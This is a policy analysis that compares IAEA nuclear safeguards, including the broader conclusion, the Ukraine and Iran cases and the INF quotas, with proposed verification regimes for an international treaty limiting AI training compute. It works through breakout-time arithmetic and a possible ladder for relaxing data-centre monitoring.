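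The IAEA could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine for 2020. In its *Statement of the delegation of Ukraine at the UN General Assembly*, Ukraine said the only reason was the Russian occupation of Crimea and parts of Donetsk and Luhansk. The EU gave a similar explanation in June 2026, when the IAEA had again withheld the conclusion. The EU blamed conditions outside Ukraine's control and noted that the agency had found no sign of a proliferation concern. Ukraine was under integrated safeguards in 2019, but the IAEA no longer listed it among such states for 2023.

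The agency is right to withhold the conclusion for Ukraine, because it cannot vouch for "all nuclear material" in a country when it has no access to some of it. But the usual remedy of more inspections would help little, because inspecting reactors under Kyiv's control would reveal almost nothing about Sevastopol. The rule also lets one government damage another's record by occupying its territory, which a Ukrainian diplomat called "exceptional and unprecedented" in Ukrinform's *IAEA has no access to control of nuclear material*.

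Japan kept the conclusion after the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi power plant, even though inspectors could not reach the fuel in three damaged reactors. By the end of 2019 they had re-verified about 83% of the nuclear material on the site. They monitored the damaged units with remote cameras and radiation detectors and visited often at short notice, so that nobody could remove the fuel without the IAEA knowing. The agency could not measure this fuel but could be fairly sure it had not moved, whereas it had no comparable way to check in Sevastopol.

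### Why withdrawal is harder than the grant

A government that loses the broader conclusion may feel accused. The IAEA softens this by listing Libya and Ukraine alphabetically among all the protocol states whose evaluations are still in progress, including many that have never had the conclusion. It explained Libya's case in a footnote to a report. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Nuclear Oversight Grew in 2019* noted that the agency gave this report only to member states. The shared list is tactful, but it makes a state that inspectors cannot reach look the same as one that will not answer their questions. A public label such as "access lost, no concern found" would be fairer to Ukraine and would make it easier to recognise when a state has lost the conclusion because of suspicion.

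Neither Libya nor Ukraine lost the broader conclusion because the IAEA suspected it of hiding something, so it is uncertain how governments would react if a state lost it for that reason. A dispute over Iran gives some idea. In 2018 Israeli agents stole documents about Iran's nuclear programme from a site in Tehran. The IAEA used information from the documents to request a visit to a location in the city's suburbs, where inspectors took six environmental samples in February 2019. Laboratories found particles of processed uranium, although Iran had declared neither the material nor the location.

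By November, nine months after the sampling, Iran had still not explained the particles, and the agency's acting head called a special Board meeting. *Iran on the Boil in the IAEA Boardroom* (Hibbs, 2020) reports that the United States and most Western members supported the demand for an urgent answer, while China asked the agency to be impartial. Russia opposed the urgency, arguing that the IAEA was singling Iran out and that there was no proliferation threat.

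That dispute concerned laboratory evidence from a country already under heavy suspicion. Withdrawing the conclusion from a well-regarded state because of a few unanswered questions would be harder still. If IAEA staff withdrew it wrongly, they would offend an honest government and pay for unnecessary inspections, whereas the mistake of wrongly keeping it might never be discovered. Both are reasons for them to wait another year.

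The agency also needs inspectors who know the sites. After it reduces visits to a country, experienced inspectors move to other work or retire, and the government can object to their replacements. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors, about a third of the agency's most experienced group for the country, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024*. Iran said it was responding to what it called political abuse of the IAEA by Western governments. The IAEA said the decision had seriously affected its work, particularly at the enrichment plants.

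An inspectorate can keep a team ready to return. The IAEA has not been able to apply safeguards in North Korea since April 2009, but it still trains inspectors for a return, maintains their equipment, studies satellite images and builds three-dimensional models of the facilities. The IAEA regards North Korea as dangerous, however, and would find it much harder to persuade its members to pay for the same readiness in countries that have just earned fewer inspections.

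### Gaps in Iran's record

Iran's case shows what happens to an inspectorate's knowledge when monitoring stops for several years, although Iran was never under integrated safeguards and the IAEA never drew the broader conclusion for it. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted far more monitoring than its safeguards agreement required. It ended this extra monitoring in 2021, after the United States had left the deal.

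| Date | Change in monitoring |
|---|---|
| January 2016 | Iran begins to apply its additional protocol provisionally, together with the deal's extra monitoring |
| February 2021 | Iran stops both |
| June 2022 | Iran removes the cameras and other equipment installed for the deal |
| May 2023 | The IAEA reports new cameras at workshops in Isfahan that make centrifuge parts |
| June 2025 | Israel and the United States attack nuclear sites; the IAEA withdraws its inspectors |
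| September 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections |
| November 2025 | Inspectors have returned to many undamaged sites; Iran ends the Cairo agreement |
| February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again; the IAEA stops verification |
| June 2026 | The IAEA inspects the Bushehr power plant |

Before February 2021, inspectors could visit the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow daily. They monitored centrifuges in storage and counted new rotor tubes and bellows, the parts that spin inside a centrifuge, so they could keep a running total of the machines Iran was able to build. Some cameras continued recording until Iran removed them in June 2022, but Iran kept the footage. If it had handed the recordings over intact, the IAEA could have filled in much of that period. After the removal, there was no new footage that Iran could hand over.

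Inspectors cannot recover the lost history simply by returning. Suppose Iran's workshops can make parts for 100 centrifuges a month (an invented figure). After four years without monitoring, Iran could have up to 4,800 machines that the agency has never counted. Inspectors could verify every centrifuge Iran showed them and still not know whether there were others. They could study purchase records and question staff, but a government that wanted to hide machines would also falsify the paperwork.

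Until June 2025, inspectors were still measuring Iran's enriched uranium, which limited the danger from the missing centrifuge records. A secret enrichment plant needs uranium, and inspectors would probably have noticed if Iran had diverted a large amount from its declared stock. A state could start with undeclared ore instead, but it would then have to do far more enrichment work.

The June 2025 attacks ended this check as well. In its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the attacks began, all but 8 kg of which it had verified. The stock contained up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Under the IAEA's timeliness goal, inspectors should check such material every month, but by June 2026 they had not verified it for almost a year.

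The IAEA does not know where the uranium is. Some of it had been stored in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where satellite images showed vehicles regularly moving around the entrance but could not show what they carried. At Fukushima, by contrast, the agency could use detectors and short-notice visits to check that unreachable fuel stayed in place. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group, criticised the IAEA for leaving other possible storage places out of its report, including Fordow and tunnels near Natanz.

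Iran has also stopped giving early notice of new plants. In February 2021 it abandoned a rule that requires states to send the IAEA design information as soon as they decide to build. The older rule normally allowed states to wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran has since declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan whose exact location the agency does not know. Inspectors had planned to examine the plant in June 2025 but cancelled because of the attacks.

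Access improved briefly in the autumn. On 19 November 2025 the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities, though full inspections had not resumed. The next day the Board demanded more information, and Iran terminated the Cairo agreement. Between the attacks of February 2026 and early June, inspectors reached only the Bushehr power plant, which accounts for three of the 22 facilities on Iran's list.

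Iran argued that military attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The practical part of this argument has some force, since bombed tunnels are hard to inspect during a war and detailed reports on surviving material could help an attacker. But it does not explain why normal safeguards would be impracticable at the 13 facilities that the June 2025 attacks spared, several of which inspectors visited that autumn. It also cannot explain the missing centrifuge records, because Iran had ended centrifuge monitoring more than four years before the attacks.

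### Reducing inspections by calendar

Other agreements have avoided the argument over confidence by scheduling cuts in inspections in advance. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, with none after 2001.

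The inspection quota under the INF Treaty sensibly fell over time, because the two sides had to destroy their missiles within three years and there was less to check afterwards. The reductions did not require either side to declare the other trustworthy, and neither could interpret a smaller quota as a favour or its end as an insult. But the ban on the missiles had no end date, and it remained in force for 18 years after routine inspections ended. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, which Russia denied, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Continued inspections might not have settled the dispute, because inspectors had been allowed to visit only certain listed sites, but the timetable included no way to resume them when the accusation arose.

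The 2015 Iran deal also used fixed dates. It capped Iran's enrichment level and its stock of enriched uranium for 15 years, but provided for monitoring of centrifuge rotors and bellows for 20 years and of uranium ore concentrate for 25. This was good design, because monitoring matters most when a state becomes free to expand its program.

The deal gave the broader conclusion a limited role. In the resolution endorsing the deal, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), the Security Council asked the IAEA to report as soon as it reached the conclusion for Iran. Several restrictions were to end eight years after the deal's adoption or when the IAEA drew the conclusion, whichever came first. They would therefore end after eight years even if the IAEA still had unanswered questions. A more cautious rule would keep the restrictions until eight years had passed and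 the IAEA had drawn the conclusion.

| Rule | What it rewards | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly broader conclusion | Giving access and answering questions | How long the state has waited, and whether it caused a loss of access |
| INF quota | Staying in the treaty as the years pass | What inspectors found, and new suspicions |
| Dates in the Iran deal | Waiting for the limits to expire, with an earlier end to some if the IAEA is satisfied | Questions still open when a date arrives |

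A fixed schedule for reducing inspections suits a task that shrinks predictably, such as destroying a known number of missiles. When the concern is what a state may be hiding, it is better to base reductions on a finding, because the passage of time does not make a secret plant less likely. However, relying on a finding leaves the state dependent on the inspectorate's judgement. Morocco waited 14 years for its first broader conclusion, whereas each side in the INF Treaty knew from the start how many inspections to expect.

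The Iran deal also had an emergency provision called snapback. If a participant complained of serious violations, earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Because restoration was the default, a permanent member could not use its veto to block it. By November 2025 the earlier resolutions were back in effect, according to the *U.S. Statement* (2025). But snapback restored only legal obligations, and inspectors still could not visit the enrichment plants the following June.

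### Acting within the breakout time

Whether a reduction is safe depends on whether the inspectorate can reverse it in time. Breakout time runs from the start of a violation to the completion of what the treaty forbids. In that time, four things have to happen:

time to notice + time to decide + time to regain access + time to respond < breakout time

The IAEA estimates that a state could turn compounds of highly enriched uranium into weapon parts in one to three weeks. After the June 2025 attacks, Iran and the agency took 11 weeks just to agree on inspection procedures, and the agreement lasted ten weeks. Restoring inspections after doubts arise is too slow for such material, so an inspectorate has to maintain them.

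Spent fuel leaves more time, but only if the state has no secret reprocessing plant. With one, it could finish the weapon parts in one to three months. If it first had to spend two years building the plant, even a 16-month wait for the IAEA's yearly report would leave eight months to regain access and respond. That margin depends on inspectors noticing the construction when it begins. If they found out a year later, the yearly report would not arrive in time.

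A state can also lengthen every term in the sum except the last by delaying visas, disputing the evidence and asking for new talks about procedures. An agreement can limit these delays by making extra checks begin automatically after a fixed number of missed visits or camera outages, without anyone having to prove bad intent first. This rule would start the response sooner, but it would need an exception for cases like Ukraine's, where another government blocks the inspectors, and it would not help against a state that refused all access. The deadline would depend on the activity, and the breakout time for AI training could be quite different.

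The order in which monitoring declines matters too. Inspectors who resume visits cannot recover footage of production they missed, so it is safer to cut visits while the cameras, seals and accounts continue. Integrated safeguards broadly follow this order. The reverse happened in Iran, whose government took down the cameras in 2022 and boasted of 448 IAEA inspections that year, more than in Japan and Canada combined.

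## How far the model fits a treaty on AI computing power

No treaty on AI computing power exists, so any comparison with nuclear safeguards has to rely on proposals. Most of them focus on training, the long computation in which an AI model learns from data. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a handful of factories, so inspectors could count them. The proposals measure a training run by the number of operations, meaning individual additions and multiplications, that the chips perform.

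### What the proposals would verify

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, and want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until it is safe to do so. Their draft sorts training runs by size:

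| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors at the site, approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ | Banned |

Developers had already passed the banned level by 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

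Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit of measurement, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would have 120 days to submit a register of these chips and would update it at least every 90 days. They would also give two weeks' notice before moving any.

States would accept continuous on-site verification at declared clusters. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and re-run declared jobs to check that the operator had described them correctly. If inspectors could not establish what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

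The draft allows verification to be lighter or heavier, but it does not offer lighter verification as a reward for a good record. The treaty's technical body would vary its methods according to how likely a cluster is to run AI and how sensitive it is for national security. A military site might get more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. *Article VII* from If Anyone Builds It, another version of the text, uses the same two criteria. Neither criterion depends on a state's record, so a country with 20 clean years would face the same continuous checks as a new member.

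Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, leave the rules open and ask how states could check them. They divide the work into confirming that declared computing follows the rules and confirming that no undeclared computing takes place. For both tasks they propose six largely independent layers:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
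- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They limit the problem to thousands of chips running for several months. Within that scope, they think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, but a state could probably still evade the three technical layers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. Counters built into chips, for example, might need up to four years of development and another four to become common enough. A treaty signed soon would therefore depend heavily on inspectors, cameras and informants.

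Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. She discusses three in detail. She considers a public database of open-source information highly feasible because it needs nobody's permission. She rates the feasibility of voluntary reporting by companies as medium, and that of itemised hardware inventories as low because no international body can demand them. Chip accounts would depend on those inventories. Krawec excludes the safeguards agreements and the additional protocol, so her mapping does not cover the legal terms on which the IAEA reduces inspections.

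### What governments have agreed

Governments are discussing much less than a treaty on AI computing power. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start official talks on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September they added a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In the announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits but set no limits on chips or training. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

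The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

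Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). These controls would complicate an opening declaration, because a full register of chips in China would include any that buyers had obtained in breach of American rules. A treaty would probably need an amnesty for them.

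Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, whereas China wants the United Nations to have a central role. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that September's limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations will allow. The United States has gone somewhat further at home, where six companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, but that accord gives other governments no access.

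### Where the nuclear parts fit and where they fail

The training threshold is the counterpart of the significant quantity. Both turn a vague danger into a number that inspectors can plan around. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics, but nobody knows how many operations it would take to produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ operations because they expect models below that threshold to be safe with the methods of 2025, and they describe their numbers as guesses.

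Finished models are also harder to contain than plutonium, because anyone with a copy can make more. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ operations each, and had published many of them for download. Inspectors cannot recall those copies, so the draft's only aim for these models is to prevent large amounts of further training.

Material accounts correspond to chip accounts, and in one respect chips are easier. They are whole objects, often with serial numbers, so counting them involves none of the measurement error that troubles a reprocessing plant. But plutonium in a sealed container cannot be turned into a weapon without someone opening it, whereas a chip in its declared rack may be training a forbidden model. Inspectors therefore need a second account, of what the chips did with their time. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify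 International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how an operator could record each job, let inspectors verify the records and then show that too little time was left over for a violation:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − chip-hours of verified work

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. It supplies 876 million chip-hours a year, and a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations needs about 700,000 of them, or less than 0.1%. If inspectors verified 99% of the year's work, the other 1% would be enough for 12 such runs. The problem is about as bad at a large reprocessing plant, where a 1% measurement error can hide ten significant quantities of plutonium.

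Automatic classifiers are not yet close to that accuracy. Ansari cites a 95% success rate at recognising AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic, but only where operators cooperate. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against an operator who disguises the work. Seals carry over well to chips that are switched off, because inspectors only have to confirm that the chips have stayed off.

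Access beyond declared data centres would serve the same purpose as the additional protocol. The draft provides for challenge inspections of places where a party suspects a violation. The inspections need approval from an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China and takes its proactive decisions by consensus. These rules appear to let either country block an inspection of itself. States that accept an additional protocol offer wider access in exchange for fewer routine checks. A government could not make that trade under the draft, which makes wider access compulsory from the start.

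Hidden chips would be easier to search for than hidden uranium in one respect, because chip production is more concentrated. Many countries have uranium deposits, but a single company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces around 90% of the most advanced processors. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory, although China is building its own supply chain. But they could not use environmental sampling, one of their best tools, because a finished training run leaves no residue to sample.

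Finally, the broader conclusion corresponds to a finding that no large undeclared cluster exists, which would have to specify what size counts as large. Scher and colleagues think that 100,000 chips in one place are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. A state could also spread a large training run over many small sites, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of looking for buildings.

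If inspectors could account for every chip ever made, they would know that no hidden cluster existed, however widely a state had scattered it. The IAEA has never had such a complete starting point for uranium. But companies sold chips for years before anyone thought of a register. If sales records showed a million chips in a country and were wrong by 1% (invented figures), 10,000 chips could be unaccounted for.

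### How long a violation would take

Ten thousand chips could break the draft's limit within days. For a forbidden training run,

breakout time = C / (N × p × u)

where C is the number of operations, N the number of chips, p the peak speed of one chip and u the share of that speed it achieves in practice. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so p is about 10¹⁵. A reasonable value for u is 0.4, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

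Scher and colleagues assume simpler 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which makes the same chip about 2.5 times as fast. Newer chips are similarly faster, with Nvidia's B200 performing a little over twice as many 16-bit operations a second as the H100. The last column of the table assumes that a chip achieves the faster rate of 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Operations | Chips | H100, 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 2.5 times as fast |
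|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 29 days | 12 days |
| 10²⁶ | 10,000 | 290 days | 116 days |
| 10²⁴ | 10,000 | 3 days | 28 hours |
| 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days |
| 10²⁴ | 100 | 290 days | 116 days |
| 10²⁴ | 16 | 5 years | 2 years |

The 16-chip row shows why the draft does not cover smaller clusters. The EU's AI Act falls between the two levels in the table. It adds duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations but does not ban them.

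These times determine how often inspectors have to visit. In the worst case, a run starts just after they leave, and they notice it at the next visit. Suppose governments then need 60 days to agree on what happened and stop it (an invented figure). The run must take longer than the interval between visits plus those 60 days, which limits the size of the cluster. At the faster rate, the limits are:

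| Monitoring | Largest cluster if 10²⁴ operations are banned | Largest cluster if 10²⁶ are banned |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly visit | 27 chips | 2,700 chips |
| Monthly visit | 130 chips | 13,000 chips |
| Sensors that raise the alarm at once | 190 chips | 19,000 chips |

Under the draft's limit, yearly visits would be enough only for clusters just over the size that must be declared. Monthly visits would be enough for a well-equipped university laboratory, and anything much bigger would need continuous sensors. Under a treaty that banned only runs above 10²⁶, inspectors could visit sites with a few thousand chips once a year. These figures also assume that inspectors can tell at each visit what has happened since the last one, which requires records that the operator cannot alter.

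Large sites would need a way to stop or slow a run automatically, in addition to sensors, because with 10,000 chips even an immediate alarm would leave governments 28 hours to respond. The draft lists remote deactivation of chips as one possible method. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the network, and suggest groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside it. The slow links could carry text to and from users but could not keep up with the data that chips exchange during training. A group of 128 chips would need about 90 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, even at the faster rate.

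Governments would have more time if the treaty limit were well below the level of real danger. If training a dangerous model took 10²⁶ operations, a site with 10,000 chips that passed 10²⁴ on the second day would need almost four more months to reach 10²⁶. The draft sets its limit low partly to leave such a margin, but nobody knows how large it is. A violator could also start from a published model, and 10,000 chips could pass the separate 10²³ limit on further training in less than three hours.

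### How better algorithms shorten the time

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years.

Ho and colleagues estimated in a 2024 study that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, but the estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The table applies that range to 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation and a capability that initially takes 10²⁶ operations.

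| Computation needed halves every | Yearly reduction | Time now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 290 days | 160 days | 88 days |
| About 8 months | 3-fold | 290 days | 96 days | 32 days |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 290 days | 55 days | 10 days |

Monthly visits with 60 days to respond would barely be enough after two years at the slowest rate, or after one year at the middle rate. The study used data up to 2023, so the current rate could lie outside this range. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar advance would reduce 290 days to 40 with little warning.

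A compute treaty would have to keep lowering its thresholds to block the same AI capability, because the computing power needed to reach it keeps falling. The IAEA has never had this problem. A better centrifuge can shorten the time a state needs to enrich uranium, but it does not reduce the amount of uranium in a bomb. Scher and colleagues note that the size of cluster worth monitoring would shrink at the same rate as the thresholds. If the thresholds fell to a third of their level each year, the 16-chip limit would drop to about five chips after one year and two after the next, and ordinary home computers would eventually be worth monitoring.

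The draft treaty bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence and allows only listed techniques in larger training runs. The head of the technical body could also lower a threshold immediately for security reasons, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Executive Council's approval. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so intelligence agencies and interviewers could follow much of it. But inspectors can't detect an idea by the space or electricity it uses, and a small team could improve an algorithm without a large cluster. The research ban is therefore the hardest part of the draft to verify, yet the inspection intervals depend on it.

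### Whether AI training has a step that inspectors could see

The IAEA could inspect spent fuel less often because using it in a bomb requires a reprocessing plant, which analysts can look for. A large data centre needs no comparable facility to break a treaty on computing power. Chips running a model for users in the morning can start training a new one in the afternoon, with different software and no new building. In this respect they resemble separated plutonium, which inspectors checked every month under the standard timetable. Even certainty that no hidden cluster existed would not justify fewer checks on 10,000 declared chips, because those chips are enough for a violation.

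A treaty could create the missing step by imposing the network limits that Scher and Thiergart describe. An operator would then have to rewire the site before starting a large run, and seals or cameras could reveal the rewiring. The warning would be short, since technicians can probably replace cables much faster than a state can build a reprocessing plant.

Chips that can run finished models but cannot train new ones would give more time. A state that had only such chips would need to buy or make training chips, and the few factories that can produce those are easy to watch. In this respect, the restricted chips would be similar to spent fuel. Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips among the technologies that need early development, so a treaty signed now could not rely on them.

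Destroying chips would have the same effect, but with much greater drawbacks. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled existing chips and the industry that makes them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild enough to violate the treaty. They decided against this because it would also end the safe uses of AI, though their draft allows caps on yearly chip production.

Owners of small sites already have to take a step of this kind. Someone with 100 chips cannot complete a forbidden run quickly without gathering more chips or linking up with other sites, and chip registers and network records could reveal either. A finding that nobody was secretly assembling a larger cluster would therefore be a good reason to visit small sites less often. Under the draft's limit, this reasoning applies to sites with up to roughly 130 chips, while companies train their leading models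 on thousands.

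## Rules for relaxing data centre monitoring and how they could fail

Several researchers have proposed lighter AI monitoring for some countries or data centres than for others, but their proposals rarely take a good record of compliance into account. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that oversight should be proportionate to risk and measures risk by the size of a training run. Runs below 10²⁶ operations would escape the extra scrutiny, and governments would raise that threshold over time so that only a few leading systems remained above it. Auditors of the largest data centres would receive regular usage reports and could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not answer in time might be busy with an unreported training run. Visits by inspectors might follow later.

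Belfield would reward compliance with access to advanced chips. A country without certified regulation could not import the most advanced chips, and a company that refused oversight could not accumulate them. A compliant country could buy chips, but it would not face fewer checks after years of good behaviour.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues varies monitoring by site, but one rule depends on the state. Before a member could buy machines for making AI chips, the Executive Council would assess the risk that the member would divert them or leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues also expect fewer inspections once chips contain reliable monitoring features, which they think will take another two to five years to develop. Countries would benefit from these features whatever their record.

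Other proposals would increase monitoring when something looks wrong. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article on lessons from arms control for AI negotiators, lists closer inspection as one of several graduated penalties for a breach. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, propose a worldwide monitoring network, with routine visits to the most important sites and extra inspections when the data show an anomaly.

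The United States has tried tiers in its chip export controls. Its AI Diffusion Framework sorted countries into groups. According to Fudan University in Shanghai, a draft rule that leaked in March 2026 would have sorted purchases by size, starting with orders of fewer than 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, but the government withdrew the draft before issuing it. These tiers concern who may buy chips, not when inspectors could visit less often.

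### A possible ladder

A rule that relaxes monitoring after a clean record would therefore have to borrow from nuclear safeguards. The ladder in the table is an illustration that combines nuclear practice with the monitoring methods in these proposals, not a published plan.

| Part of the ladder | What it saves | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Full monitoring at first, with inspectors based at every large site | Nothing | The site's secrets, to foreign inspectors every day |
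| Fewer visits once the country has granted wider access and inspectors have found nothing suspicious | Most of the inspectors' time | The sensors, to tampering between visits |
| Random visits at short notice, at every stage | Some visits, because unpredictable ones deter more than scheduled ones | The operator, to disruption |
| Sensors and chip accounts that stay permanently | Little directly, but they make fewer visits possible | The stored data, to later analysis by a rival |
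| Automatic return to full monitoring if data stop or a government refuses access | Weeks of argument over whether to respond | Honest countries, to false alarms |

Full monitoring could take many inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years under the INF Treaty and checked every truck that left. At that rate, a country with 20 large data centres would need 600 inspectors, six times as many as the roughly 100 who enforce the worldwide ban on chemical weapons. A data centre probably needs fewer than 30. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each American nuclear power plant, and with two per site the 20 data centres would need 40.

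These inspectors would have many tasks at the start. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an overview of verification methods, lists counting chips, examining them for tampering, auditing security and installing cameras. Scher and Thiergart propose pointing the cameras at the chips so that nobody could add, remove or modify one unseen. They also propose that both sides watch the gates, and think existing fences and cameras are probably good enough for this.

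Inspectors should not visit less often until the sensors work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a crash programme could make a few key data centres verifiable in about a year, and that a more robust system covering more chips would take one to three years of intense effort. The country could earn its clean finding during that time. Inspectors would need access to suspected secret sites. They would also need the records of companies that supply data centres because, according to Baker and colleagues, a data centre has many specialised parts besides its chips.

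Most of the saving comes from withdrawing the resident inspectors. Forty residents working 220 days a year provide 8,800 person-days. If three inspectors instead visited each of the 20 sites for two days a month, the visits would take 1,440 person-days a year, a saving of 84%. Reducing the visits to four a year at each site would save only another 960 person-days, which would seldom justify the extra risk.

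Random timing makes the remaining visits more useful. A country that knew the date of each monthly visit could start a 29-day training run just after one and finish before the next. If the year's 12 visits fell on random days, at least one would coincide with the run about 63% of the time. But 10,000 fast chips could pass the draft treaty's limit in 28 hours, and the chance of a visit during a run that short is only about 4%. At large sites, visits therefore mainly serve to check that nobody has interfered with the sensors.

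This relies heavily on equipment that mostly does not exist yet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that taps a cluster's network cables and captures the traffic so that both sides can check it later. Ansari cites a four-level framework for auditing AI whose highest level includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. The framework describes that level as not yet feasible.

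An automatic return to full monitoring would avoid a weakness of older treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that governments tend not to demand a challenge inspection when the suspect has a powerful patron. They would let anomalies in computing data trigger the inspection, so that no government has to make an accusation. But some anomalies would come from faulty equipment. If each of the 20 sites had a 10% chance a year of a serious but accidental data failure, at least one would fail in 88% of years, so a rule that restored full monitoring across the country after any failure would rarely let relaxed monitoring last. A better rule would restore full monitoring only at the affected site, and extend it to the whole country only if several sites failed together or the government refused access.

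### What a clean record proves

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a country means to cheat, and inspectors have a 50% chance each year of catching it if it does. If it starts cheating at once, three clean years lower the 10% to about 1.4%. But a government that has read the rules knows that monitoring will become lighter, so it may wait. The general formula is

chance of cheating after *n* clean years = *q* × *s* / (1 − *q* + *q* × *s*)

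where *q* is the original chance and *s* is the share of would-be cheaters who would still have a clean record. If a share *w* of them wait and inspectors catch the others with probability *d* each year, then *s* = *w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *d*)ⁿ.

| Clean years | Nobody waits | Half wait | All wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 7.7% | 10% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 5.9% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 5.3% | 10% |

A longer trial hardly helps in the middle column, because after three years nearly all the remaining risk comes from countries that have not yet started violating. Better inspections in those years would not help either, because even perfect monitoring cannot detect a violation that a government has only planned.

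How many governments would wait for monitoring to be relaxed before cheating depends on what they stand to gain. Daley raises the possibility that a large enough lead in AI could give its holder a lasting and decisive advantage. A government that believed this might think it worthwhile to build trust for several years in order to carry out one forbidden training run.

The record also covers only the places where inspectors could have detected a violation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines security features built into AI chips, makes this point about data centres that keep verifiable records of their work. Such records can support a claim that no significant forbidden work took place at that site, but they provide no evidence about sites without the same equipment. If the country would cheat in a hidden cluster that inspectors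 have only a 10% chance a year of finding, three years without a detection lower the original 10% probability of cheating to just 7.5%.

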